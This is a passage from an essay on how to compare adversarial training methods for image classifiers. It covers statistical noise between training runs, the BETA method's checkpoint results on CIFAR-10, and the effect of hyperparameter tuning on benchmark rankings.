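| 4,000 | 0.63 points | 1.6 | About 1 in 9 |

Anyone who has both networks can count their disagreements, but readers of a paper that gives only two percentages have to guess the number.

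A comparison of two training methods must also account for variation between training runs. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, which is typical of the more stable methods in the FastAT Benchmark, the combined standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.53 points, and the one-point lead falls to 1.9 standard errors. Training each method three times reduces the training contribution from 0.28 to 0.16 points, but reducing the contribution from the test images requires more images or further data sets.

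Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three runs has roughly a one-in-five chance of being less than half the true value.

When a study compares many methods, some will lead by luck. If 19 fast methods were all exactly as robust as a baseline, and each comparison had a one-in-40 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be nearly 40%. This assumes the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true because they share a baseline. By these standards, the 0.4-point gap between averaged PGD training and NuAT on CIFAR-10 is a tie.

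### BETA and the case for reporting both checkpoints

Step 4 matters most for a method that hardly overfits. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) introduced such a method, based on an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports the same experiments and discusses how much computation the method needs.

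The method is motivated by a flaw in the usual training attack. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. In an example adapted from Robey to ten classes, one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still classifies the image correctly, although its loss is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but its loss is only about 0.7. Maximising the loss would therefore favour the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

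BETA works directly on the difference between two logits:

M_j = z_j − z_y

Here y is the correct class and j a wrong one. If M_j is positive, the network gives the wrong answer. BETA runs a separate attack for each wrong class, using gradient steps to increase M_j, and keeps the altered image with the largest M_j. The network then trains on that image with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The attacker and the network optimize different objectives, which is why the title describes the game as non-zero-sum.

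Robey reports results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint, chosen on validation images, and at the last checkpoint. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table's last two columns report the lowest score under any of four attacks: PGD-10, PGD-40, APGD and BETA itself.

| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
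|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 49.1% | 41.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, BETA training is roughly level with its rivals at the best checkpoint, where its lowest score is 0.7 points above that of PGD training and half a point below that of MART. At the last checkpoint it leads all three rivals by between three and five points, because it has lost only 0.2 points since its peak. A fair comparison needs both checkpoints, since the last alone would make BETA training look like a large advance in robustness, and the best alone would hide what sets it apart, which is how little robustness it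 loses after its peak.

The lead over PGD training at the last checkpoint depends on the attack: it is 5.5 points under PGD-10 but only 1.5 under APGD. The APGD figure looks doubtful because the last PGD-trained checkpoint scores higher under APGD than under PGD-10, although APGD should be the stronger attack. Comparing each method's lowest score gives a lead of 4.7 points.

Even the lead at the last checkpoint must be tested against a stronger baseline before it can count as an advance. The PGD network peaks at 46.7% accuracy under PGD-10, but Rice and colleagues and Pang and colleagues had reached more than 53% on nearly the same network. One of Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks still had 48.1% after its accuracy declined, which is more than ten-step BETA training ever reached here, though the training settings differed.

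BETA training also takes far more computation because it attacks each image once per class. Ten-step training on CIFAR-10 takes eight or nine times as much as PGD-10 training, and the factor grows with the number of classes. Early stopping adds about 2% more computation and recovers nearly all of the peak. A stable final checkpoint is therefore of little value to someone who can set aside 1,000 images and save checkpoints.

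A method that stays robust with further training is more useful to people who cannot select a checkpoint properly. Someone with very few labelled images may have none to spare for validation, or so few that the choice is mostly noise. Someone who keeps updating a network as new images arrive has no fixed run to pick the best epoch from. Single-step training is an intermediate case. It takes only about two forward-backward passes per image, so a PGD-10 check on 1,000 validation images after every epoch adds about 11% to the computation. Checking less often takes less computation but may miss the best epoch.

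### Shared settings or separate tuning?

Giving every method the same settings can favour the method those settings were first chosen for. Suppose method A has 50% robust accuracy at a low weight decay and 52% at a high one, while method B has 53% and 51%. A benchmark fixed at the high value ranks A first, and one fixed at the low value ranks B first. If each method gets its best setting, B wins by one percentage point.

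The FastAT Benchmark is open to this objection. Pan and Yao argue that averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method gets them. That would follow only if these techniques helped every method equally. Averaging raised PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet, so its effect varies with the data and may well vary with the method too. NuAT is the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10, but it has the lowest score of all methods on CIFAR-100 (14.4%) and on Tiny ImageNet. Its loss may be unsuited to data with many classes, or the method may have needed different settings there. Without a search over settings, the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

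Pan and Yao are also among the inventors of LIET and FGSM-UAP, which both do well in the benchmark. Nothing suggests that they favoured these methods deliberately, and averaged PGD training still beats both on CIFAR-10. But people usually know best how to set up their own method, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the comparison with the released code.

Separate tuning avoids the problem only if every method gets the same effort. Suppose each method's robust accuracy varies with a standard deviation of one point across reasonable settings. On average, the best of 20 random settings will be 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of five 1.2 points. A new method tuned with 20 trials would then lead an equally good baseline tuned with five by about 0.7 points, which is as large as many published gains.

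Brooks and colleagues tuned each method separately but did not treat them quite equally. They searched for the best weight on the margin term in the simple method, but for DyART they kept the values its inventors had used for larger networks. Their results also show why a single shared weight would not have worked. When they added DyART's exponential penalty to the simple method, accuracy under APGD was 26.8% at a weight of 25 and 49.3% at a weight of 1,000.

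Tuning can cancel the time that a fast training method saves. Three LIET runs on CIFAR-10 take longer than one run of PGD training, so a user who needs three attempts to find good settings saves no time. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, therefore argue that a fast method should work with one fixed set of settings on every data set and network. They kept their own method's settings constant and gave each competing method the single best configuration from earlier work.

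Running each method with its published settings is a sensible test of how it performs for someone who won't tune it. It is a poorer test of which loss function is better, because a rival's published settings may suit only the data for which they were chosen. A benchmark can answer both questions by reporting one table with fixed settings and another with an equal number of tuning trials per method. A ranking that holds in both tables is unlikely to be due to the settings. If the tables disagree, the difference between the methods is probably too small or too dependent on the settings to matter much.

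Research on domain generalisation produced a very similar result at about the same time. This field trains a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on a kind not used in training, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings and checkpoint, since choosing them on the test domain is not valid. In the version published in 2021, they compared fourteen algorithms on seven data sets. They gave each algorithm 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. No algorithm beat ordinary training on the pooled images by more than one point on average. As with early-stopped PGD training, part of the baseline's success against published scores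 had another cause, in this case a larger network than some earlier papers had used, and they accept that better implementations of the rival methods might still win. *ERM++ (2023)* later improved the baseline by more than 5% through better use of the training data, better selection of the weights and regularisation, and again beat the leading specialised methods.
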